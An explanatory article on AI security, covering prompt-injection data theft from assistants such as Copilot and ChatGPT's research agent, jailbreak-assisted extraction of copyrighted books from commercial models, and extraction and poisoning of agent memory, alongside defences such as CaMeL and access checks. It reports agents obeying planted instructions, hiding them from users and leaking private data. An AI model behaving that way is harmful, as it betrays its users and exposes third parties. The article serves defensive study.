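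*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email got Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system is therefore too broad. Ravia's own claim is narrower. It says EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that neither relied on specific user behaviour nor restricted which data the attacker could take.

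### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads strangers' web pages cannot leak private data if it has no access to any or no way to send it out.

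Copilot met all three conditions, but the third was missing at two points in Aim's research. The researchers had instructions that Copilot would follow and private data for it to take, but no way to send the data out. The filter removed their first links, and the browser blocked their first images. The model was just as easy to manipulate throughout, but no data left until they found another route.

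The case also shows how easily a developer can overlook the third condition. Someone reading a list of Copilot's tools would have found none for contacting outsiders, because the exit was in the program that displayed its answers. Willison warns that anything that can make a web request, load an image or show a clickable link can carry data out. Researchers have kept finding such exits:

| Flaw | What the user had to do | How the data left |
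| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Click a link in Copilot's answer | Invisible characters in the link |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | An image fetched through Teams |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Run ChatGPT's Deep Research on a Gmail account | A web request from the agent itself |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Click a link to a Microsoft site | A web request from a server |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that hid instructions in an email for ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a list of permitted sites in the user's browser would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports a three-stage attack on Copilot's enterprise search that could steal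 emails, meeting details, files and login codes. It combined instructions in a link with two conventional web vulnerabilities. Microsoft had already closed the route EchoLeak used to send data out a year earlier, but this attack used a different one.

Willison's conditions cover only data theft. In the Gray Swan competition, an attacker could make a user miss a deadline by getting the assistant to hide an email, without sending any data out. The conditions also don't predict how often an attack will work. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that has all three, which is less true of the most resistant recent models than it was of GPT-4. But Willison's objection to filters still applies to those models, because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security when attackers will look for the other 5%.

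A smaller dispute concerns what to call the underlying fault. Ravia proposes "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent, and argues that a precise name helps people build precise defences. Willison, in a 2025 note on Ravia's post, replies that this is ordinary prompt injection and needs no new term. Aim sells a product to stop scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the name. The name still has some use because it suggests checking whether an outsider's email is influencing what happens to internal files, a defence that does not depend on recognising malicious text.

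### Removing a condition

The simplest defence is to remove one of the three conditions. Most vendors choose to block the routes by which data can leave. Amazon, for instance, stopped its business assistant Amazon Q from displaying links. Users lose little from this approach, but the developer has to find every route, and Microsoft's record suggests that this is hard.

Reddy and Gujral also propose restricting untrusted content by having Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include external ones only when the user asks. According to their table of which defences should stop which steps of EchoLeak, favouring internal sources would not by itself stop data from leaving without a click, but a strict list of permitted sites would. The table rests on their reasoning rather than on test results. Its explanation refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they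 ran no experiments.

Users can undo a vendor's protections by connecting more tools. Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs that offer tools through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Willison cites GitHub's official tool server, which met all three conditions by itself. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes containing that code. A person who combines tools from several sources may create the same three conditions even if no vendor has made a mistake.

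A stricter approach limits what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses six designs that do this, from a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. All six deliberately make the agent less general, so that it can't solve arbitrary tasks.

### Tracking where data came from

An agent can keep all three abilities if the program around it controls how they combine. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Ordinary code checks the labels before the agent acts, so no model has to judge whether text looks malicious.

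The labels have to survive when the agent combines data. Suppose a value $c$ depends on two others, $a$ and $b$. A cautious rule is

$$\text{Sources}(c)=\text{Sources}(a)\cup\text{Sources}(b),$$

$$\text{Readers}(c)=\text{Readers}(a)\cap\text{Readers}(b).$$

A value computed from two inputs inherits the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. For example, if Copilot writes an answer using a stranger's email and a confidential file, the answer is treated as coming partly from the stranger, and only people cleared to read the file may see it.

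Under this rule, Copilot could have shown its answer to the employee but not sent any of it to an outside server. The check could work without recognising the email as an attack or covering every way of writing a link, but it would have to cover the web requests that the answer triggers in the browser and determine where they end up. If the policy treated the Teams service as a safe internal destination, as the browser's list did, the data would still have escaped.

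### Fixing the plan before reading: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that also has the agent decide what it will do before it reads anything untrusted. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the design with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells the assistant that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

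A privileged model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. An interpreter runs the program. For each extraction, it passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the result in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives. Text planted in the notes therefore cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole mailbox.

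Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can edit the notes can still change Bob's address, even though they can't change the plan. The assistant will then follow its plan and send the document to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers and checks those labels against a policy at every tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user first, unless the address is already trusted.

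Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this gap will narrow as models get better at planning and writing code.

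In July 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reported a harder test, using attacks that plant false data instead of commands, for example by imitating the markers that separate one record from the next. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL's two models without data tracking. Adding CaMeL's normal tracking lowered the rate only to 23.1%, while its strict mode lowered it to zero.

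The strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program pays an invoice only if an email says that the manager approved it. The payment contains no text from the email but still depends on what the email says. Normal tracking misses this dependence, whereas strict tracking treats everything that depends on the email's content as untrusted. Strict tracking is also likely to block more legitimate work, since many useful tasks depend on what an email says. The researchers extended CaMeL's policies for their test, and they warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

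Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and the user has to approve the doubtful cases. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users who get too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features that make a program's behaviour hard to verify in advance, and therefore recommends a language built for the purpose.

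CaMeL also needs a request it can turn into a plan. "Pay this invoice" is enough, but "do whatever the email asks" is not, because the actions are in the untrusted text. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests like the second. They tested ten defences on five models with an adaptive attacker. A classifier called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running the older model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions withstood the attacks, but most of the ten were either insecure or prevented the agent from doing much of its work.

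CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak from leaking data only if CaMeL's policy treated displaying an answer as an action that can send data out. The attack didn't need to change Copilot's plan, which was to search for material, write an answer to the employee's question and display it. A quarantined model that read the stranger's email alongside confidential files could still have put the attacker's image in that answer. A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because planted text can still distort a summary.

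### Attacks outside the laboratory

All four flaws in the table are researchers' demonstrations, and so are the July 2026 attacks on AI agents. One of these attacks hijacks an agent without any planted text. Constantin reports that the security company Manifold found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rates the flaw as more serious when the user has let Claude act without asking, because Claude then reads the data silently. The attack requires the victim to have installed a malicious extension, so it is harder to use against strangers than EchoLeak.

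Barracuda has also found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants, which shows that attackers have moved beyond experiments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. These findings show what attackers are trying to do, but not how often agents follow the malicious instructions or whether any particular company lost data.

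Victims may also be hard to identify. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it, and the data would have left through a Microsoft service. With ShadowLeak, the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might not have recorded it. A company that checked only its own computers could miss the theft and would have to rely on the AI provider to report it.

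## Information extraction from training data: books recovered from commercial models

The EchoLeak attack could take documents that Copilot had looked up. A language model can also give away text from its training data, even if it has no access to any file containing that text. In August and September 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale got a commercial model to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe how they did it. (Attackers can also extract the records an agent stores while it works, or copy a model's abilities by querying it in bulk, but those are separate attacks.)

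### Why models memorise text

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the real next token in each passage more likely. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar and common facts. But if the same passage keeps coming up, the model learns to predict that exact passage well. It has then memorised the passage, which means its parameters contain the text in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which the model outputs the memorised text, so a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

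Researchers usually can't look up a passage in the parameters, so they infer memorisation from what the model writes. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give the probability that a model continues a prompt $p$ with the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$ as

$$q(y \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p,\, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives each correct token a 50% probability, which would be very good for unfamiliar prose, the chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row is about one in $10^{15}$. At 99% per token, the chance is about 61%. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, and the usual minimum length is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

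Shorter matches are less convincing evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on, and at about a quarter of that rate for comparable passages it had never seen.

### Which passages models memorise

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted GPT-Neo models with the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Passages were easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens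 and 65% when given 450. These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They also ruled out better guessing as the reason larger models did well, since GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed only 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Text that appears often may also be simpler, so it is hard to tell whether repetition itself increases memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this by training new models on data in which they had inserted randomly chosen passages up to 256 times. Repetition did increase memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. A model given the passages only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end.

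Early extraction attacks recovered much less than a book. Carlini and colleagues recount that a 2020 attack on GPT-2 identified about 600 memorised examples from 40 gigabytes of training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. The longest exact passage from that attack was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

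### Extracting a book in two phases

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised heavily, which made extraction more likely to succeed.

In phase one, they took the first sentence or two of a book, gave the model the beginning and asked it to continue word for word. They compared its answer with the rest of the opening, called the target, using the score

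$$s=\frac{\text{length of the longest matching run of words}}{\text{length of the target}}.$$

The model passed if $s$ was at least 0.6. For a 20-word target, it had to produce at least 12 consecutive words, so two separate runs of eight would fail. Passing meant only that the book was worth pursuing, because an opening sentence is too short to prove much.

Gemini and Grok did as asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends versions of a request with random changes, such as odd capitals or misspellings, until one works. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book. GPT-4.1 usually needed many more attempts than Claude. For *1984*, it took 183 and Claude took six.

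In phase two, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when it refused, wrote something like "THE END", or reached a limit on the number of requests. Asking for a short piece each time helped them avoid the companies' output filters.

### Near-verbatim recall

Ahmed and colleagues measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, nearly exact passages in the right order. Requiring an exact copy of the whole book would have missed most of what the models reproduced, because they made small mistakes.

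Their program first finds every matching run of words. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. The gaps must also be of similar length in the book and in the model's output. Recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

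Suppose a model tries to reproduce a 1,000-word story. It gets the first 90 words right, changes one word, and gets the next 60 right. The rest of its text departs from the original, except for one later run of 70 correct words. The program joins the first two runs into a passage of 150 matching words and discards the run of 70 as too short. Recall is 150/1,000, or 15%, although the model got 220 words right.

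### How much they recovered

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

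(The paper's appendix gives slightly lower shares for this book, including 92.3% for Claude.)

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and 70% of *The Hobbit*, but only 2% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Across all models and books, recall was below 10% in 34 of the 45 runs that reached phase two. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700 words.

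Extraction from Claude was expensive because the model had to reprocess the growing conversation at every step. The earlier formula for such loops predicts 28.9 million input tokens for 480 rounds of 250 tokens each, and the Harry Potter run used 29.0 million. Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that there are "easier and more effective ways to pirate a book".

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported its best single run. GPT-4.1's low score reflects refusals more than a lack of memorised text. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. They recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's web application, which they couldn't do reliably through OpenAI's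 API.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed phase one. The control covers only one book, and because no model reached phase two, it doesn't directly test the recall measure. But coincidence is very unlikely to explain matching passages of thousands of words when the models were given only the opening.

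### A disputed figure of 85–90%

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) later reported extracting large portions of far more books. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. Given summaries of books left out of this training, the models reportedly reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper, who also co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, rejects that figure. It counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries also supply names and events from the book, so the model can produce a short phrase without having memorised it. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, a method that Liu and colleagues describe as producing little extraction.

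A breakdown by Liu and colleagues suggests that Cooper is right about the headline number, but that the models did reproduce large parts of some books. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or about 3% of a typical book, were in matches of 50 words or more. For *Coraline*, however, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the book in such matches. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text that safety training normally keeps a model from repeating.

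### Private records

Famous books are an easy case for extraction because copies and quotations appear all over the internet. One of the researchers who studied Llama 3.1 70B told 404 Media that even this model had memorised "essentially nothing" of many books. Ahmed and colleagues took *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel, from the same pirated collection as the other books, and all four models failed phase one on it.

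A private record that appears once should be much harder to extract, but personal details on the public web are still at risk. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. Given the text just before each one, the model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. An attacker would rarely have that text, and some of the details may have appeared on many pages.

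Wei and colleagues used invented biographies to test how much the attacker's prior knowledge matters. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, their larger model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the attacker already had most of the text, but accuracy fell sharply if the attacker knew only the name. Their training set had 100 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, so 16 copies would probably have less effect in a commercial model.

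Extraction is more likely to succeed if a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, because each record makes up a much larger share of the training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models could reproduce personal details after fine-tuning, even when those details appeared only in the inputs and not in the answers the models were trained to give.

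Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, also describe membership inference, in which an attacker tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. This could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a clinic, even if the attacker can't extract the record itself.

### How the companies responded

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice, but mention no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though the researchers don't say whether this was related to their report. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the models that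 have since replaced these four, so it is unclear how much text could be extracted from newer ones.

The results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Liu and colleagues, that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The Decoder reports that in November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's training had stored works in a model's parameters and that this infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed. Two US rulings have found that training can be fair use, but the authors who sued in those cases had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

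### What an agent inherits

An agent inherits whatever its model memorised, regardless of which tools its developer adds or removes. A user might extract a chapter of a novel from the mail assistant described earlier even if it had an empty mailbox and no web access. This would harm the author, or a person named in the memorised text, more than the agent's user.

Most of the defences against EchoLeak wouldn't help here. FIDES and CaMeL track data that enters through tools, but memorised text comes from the model and has no label identifying its source. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't inspect or change the training data, so it has to rely on the model developer's safeguards or check the agent's output for text it should not reveal.

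Tools also make memorisation harder to measure. If an agent can search the web, a long passage in its answer may come from a page it has just read, so a tester has to turn search off. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding other text around a prompt could reduce the total amount extracted, but that some passages became extractable only with the added text. A test that uses short, isolated prompts could therefore miss passages that the same model would reproduce while working as an agent.

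## Information extraction from agent memory: records recovered by asking

Many agents save records of past requests for later use. If several people share an agent, one person's records can end up in the context window while the agent is helping somebody else. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that an ordinary user could recover dozens of these records just by asking the agent questions. This extraction doesn't depend on training data, so it can expose a colleague's request from the day before.

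### How an agent finds old records

Using a language model does not change its parameters, so the program around the model has to store the agent's memory. After the agent finishes a request, the program saves what the user asked and how the agent solved it. It also saves an embedding of the request, a list of numbers of the kind that search systems like Copilot's typically use to compare texts. When a new request arrives, the program finds the $k$ closest records and puts them in the context window as worked examples, so the model can reuse a method that worked before.

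Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity. Some use edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Neither measure depends on whose record it is.

Suppose a company's staff all share an assistant that retrieves two records for each request. In this example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns time off and the second for how much it concerns money. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Sam asks, "How much time off do I have left?", which has the embedding (1, 0).

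| Stored request | Embedding | Similarity to Sam's question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom: "How much sick pay will I get during chemotherapy?" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Maria: "Will unpaid leave reduce my bonus?" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Priya: "How do I claim back a train fare?" | (0, 1) | 0 |

The program retrieves Tom's and Maria's requests, so the model's input now mentions Tom's chemotherapy. Sam's question was innocent, and the answer may mention neither colleague, but Sam could learn of the chemotherapy by asking the model to repeat its examples.

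### MEXTRA: asking for the examples

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack that recovers records from an agent's memory by asking for them. The attacker is a user who can send requests and read the replies, but cannot directly see the memory or the agent's code.

Each attacking request has two parts. One asks for earlier users' requests, and the other asks the agent to return them in the form it normally produces. The second part matters because many agents don't reply in prose. The researchers tested EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about medical records, and RAP, which shops on a website. If the attacker only asks RAP to repeat the earlier requests, the text may never reach the attacker, who might instead ask RAP to type them into the site's search box.

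A language model wrote many versions of the request, because each version could retrieve different records. If the attacker knew only what the agent was for, the versions varied in general ways. An attacker who also knew how the agent measured the similarity between requests and records could do better by varying the requests' length if the agent used edit distance, or their subject if it used cosine similarity.

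In the main tests, both agents ran on GPT-4o with 200 records in memory, and the attacker sent 30 requests. MEXTRA recovered 50 records (25%) from EHRAgent and 26 (13%) from RAP.

The attack was closer to its limit than those percentages suggest. If $n$ requests each retrieve $k$ records from a memory of $m$, the attacker can recover at most

$$\min(m,\; nk)$$

different records. EHRAgent retrieved four at a time, so the limit was 120. Many requests retrieved the same records, however, and only 55 different ones ever entered the context window. The agent disclosed 50 of those 55. RAP retrieved three at a time and disclosed 26 of the 27 different records that it retrieved. The models therefore hardly resisted at all, and the attacker's main difficulty was reaching new parts of the memory.

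Wang and colleagues also found that more records leaked when the agent retrieved more per request, and when it used edit distance instead of cosine similarity. Larger memories leaked more records too, probably because the attacker's requests retrieved fewer duplicates, but the share that a fixed number of requests can expose shrinks as the memory grows. Thirty requests that retrieve four records each can expose at most 60% of a memory of 200 records, and at most 12% of a memory of 1,000.

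### ADAM: learning from earlier answers

MEXTRA's attacker writes all the requests in advance. *ADAM* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses the answers so far to estimate what else the memory contains, and chooses the next request based on that estimate. This attacker also only needs to send queries and read the replies.

ADAM chooses its queries using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a query could return record $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy is

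$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A query scores zero if it is certain to return a record the attacker already has, and three bits if it is equally likely to return any of eight records. An attacker who has collected many diabetes records would learn more by asking about surgery, where the answer is harder to predict.

Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, compares ADAM with two other attacks, MEXTRA and Pirate. The site has the same comparison for an agent built on ReAct, a design that alternates reasoning with actions. Each range below covers four models: GPT-4 (listed as "ChatGPT-4"), Qwen2 72B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

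| Attack | Score on EHRAgent | Score on ReAct agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADAM | 76–82 | 70–81 |
| Pirate | 38–58 | 46–51 |
| MEXTRA | 45–55 | 36–40 |

These scores, which the site labels "equality", are probably counts of different records recovered. A second column gives each score as a percentage of 90, the most that 30 queries can retrieve at three records each. If so, ADAM recovered 84–91% of that maximum from EHRAgent, and MEXTRA recovered 50–61%. If the memory held 200 records, as in the MEXTRA tests, ADAM's best result would be 41% of them.

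Lyu and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 100%, but this does not mean that ADAM extracted every record in memory. ADAM also scored 71 on RAP, so the attack works on several kinds of agent. It recovered nearly as much from the two small models as from GPT-4, which makes sense if the attack mostly depends on what the program retrieves. All four models are now old, and newer ones might refuse more often.

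### Personal data seen during a task

An agent can also leak data that it has just looked up. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated banking assistant from the AgentDojo benchmark. While working on a task for its user, the agent read a planted message, supposedly from the user, asking it to email a stranger certain personal details that it had already seen during the task.

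Across 16 tasks and six models, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% for Llama 4. The rates depended heavily on what the message requested:

| Details requested | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Password only | No success, except against Llama 4 |
| Other details, such as balance and address | 93% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% against Llama 4 |
| Password and one other detail | Password leaked in 18.75% of tests on GPT-3.5 and 12.5% on Llama 4, but never on the other models |
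| Password and two other details | Password leaked at least once on every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The models had apparently learned to protect passwords in particular, since the Claude model that never sent a password alone nearly always sent a balance or an address. Alizadeh and colleagues think that asking for more details at once makes a password leak more likely, but the evidence is thin. With 16 tasks, 18.75% is three leaks, and GPT-3.5 went from three leaks to none when the message included a request for an extra detail.

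The type of task mattered too. In a larger set of 48 tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They worked more often when the user wanted account information or help logging in, and less often when the user wanted to transfer money. A request for personal details stands out less when the agent is already collecting them.

All six models are out of date, and the Gray Swan results show that later Claude models are much harder to hijack with planted text. The tendency to protect passwords more than other data may still matter, because leaking a medical or financial record can do harm even if nothing in it looks like a secret. In the Agents of Chaos study, agents with real mailboxes also gave strangers their owners' correspondence.

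### Access checks and rules in the prompt

A developer could add a rule to the system prompt, such as "Never reveal another user's records." This makes the model less likely to repeat Tom's record, but the record is still in its context window, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. The rule is also hard to apply, because the program has given the model those records to use in its answer.

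An access check is ordinary code that runs before retrieval. Without one, the program looks for the $k$ closest records in the whole memory $M$. With one, it searches only

$$M_u=\{r\in M : \text{user } u \text{ may read } r\}.$$

Tom's record is not in Sam's set, so it never reaches the model when Sam asks a question, and no wording can make the model repeat it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of restricted retrieval one of five requirements for a secure memory.

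The program has to check which records Sam can read before it ranks them. If it first picked the two closest records and then removed those he can't read, it would discard both Tom's and Maria's. Sam might then miss a useful record of his own that ranked third, and he could guess from the missing results that colleagues had asked something similar.

No one seems to have published measurements of how much access checks reduce extraction. A working check should completely stop attacks like MEXTRA and ADAM, since the attacker could retrieve only records they already have permission to read. Deciding who has permission is harder, because programs often merge old records into summaries, and a summary may draw on several people's requests. The rule from FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling data, would let a user read a summary only if they could read everything that went into it. This is safe,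 but it could make most of a shared memory unavailable.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that a defence that relies on wording can fail on new tasks. When they repeated the user's instructions to GPT-4o after every tool call, no attack succeeded on the original 16 tasks, but the defence lost most of its effect on a larger set. When they instead restricted the agent to the tools its task needed, the attack success rate was 3.1% on the original tasks and near zero on the larger set. A classifier that scanned tool results for planted commands also did well on both sets, but it stopped the agent from completing many of the extra tasks.

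### When each user has a separate memory

Giving every user a separate memory is the simplest access policy. Sam can't recover Tom's records, because the program never searches Tom's memory when responding to Sam. But the agent also can't apply what it learned from Tom's request to anyone else's.

Separate memories don't stop an attacker who gets into the user's own session. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents SPORE, an attack by a malicious tool that the agent uses. The tool's output leaves a command in the agent's short-term memory. Later outputs contain only short texts on different subjects, which make the agent retrieve the user's records on those subjects. Retrieval is more precise because these texts don't include the command, so its wording doesn't affect their embedding. The tool chooses subjects that cover parts of the memory it hasn't reached yet, much as ADAM does.

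SPORE recovered 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often the user's requests triggered it, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. The access check would have worked correctly, because the agent was retrieving the user's own records for the user.

Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes Memory Heist, an attack that exploits the same gap through instructions hidden in a web page. The instructions trick a browsing agent into sending out what it has stored about its user. Long-term memory makes this kind of theft worse because it supplies private data, one of Willison's three conditions, even when the user's current task involves none.

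### Storing less, filtering answers and setting traps

Some defences try to limit the damage after an attacker has reached the memory, for example by storing short summaries of key facts instead of full conversations. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that this substantially reduced extraction, with little loss in the agent's ability to answer questions that needed the user's history.

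The researchers planted random strings in earlier conversations and then tried to recover them by asking directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, or pretending to be a developer. They counted a leak only if the agent reproduced a string exactly. This criterion is unambiguous, but it may make summaries look safer than they are. A summary can easily drop a random string, but it would probably keep the fact that Tom is having chemotherapy, which he would want to hide. Summaries can also make deletion less reliable, because information may survive in a summary after the user deletes the original record.

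Output filters check the agent's reply before the user sees it. They can catch card numbers and other data with a fixed format, but Tom's question about sick pay has none. An attacker can also ask for a translation, or for a small piece at a time, as Ahmed and colleagues did with books. A filter could compare each reply with other users' records, but if the system can identify those records, it could more easily avoid retrieving them. Published measurements of output filters on agent memory are hard to find.

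*MemPot* plants decoy records that attackers are likely to retrieve and ordinary users are not. After each request, it updates a running test of whether the user is an attacker. If attackers hit a decoy in half of their requests and ordinary users in 5%, each hit multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by ten, and three hits in a row multiply them by 1,000. The attacker may already have some real records by then, and could continue from another account. An attacker who knows about the decoys might also learn to avoid them. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and found that researchers have rarely tested defences against attackers who adapt to them.

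### Writing false records

Extraction attacks read records from an agent's memory, while poisoning attacks write false or malicious records that the agent later retrieves and acts on. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides attacks on agent memory into these two types. Poisoning can affect people who never interact with the attacker.

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison a shared memory just by asking questions. In one test, the attacker tried to make a medical agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. They asked about the first patient and added text that led the agent to reason from that patient to the second one. The agent saved its reasoning as a successful example. The attacker then repeated the process with less and less added text, until the stored request looked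 normal. When a doctor later asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve that example and copy its mistake.

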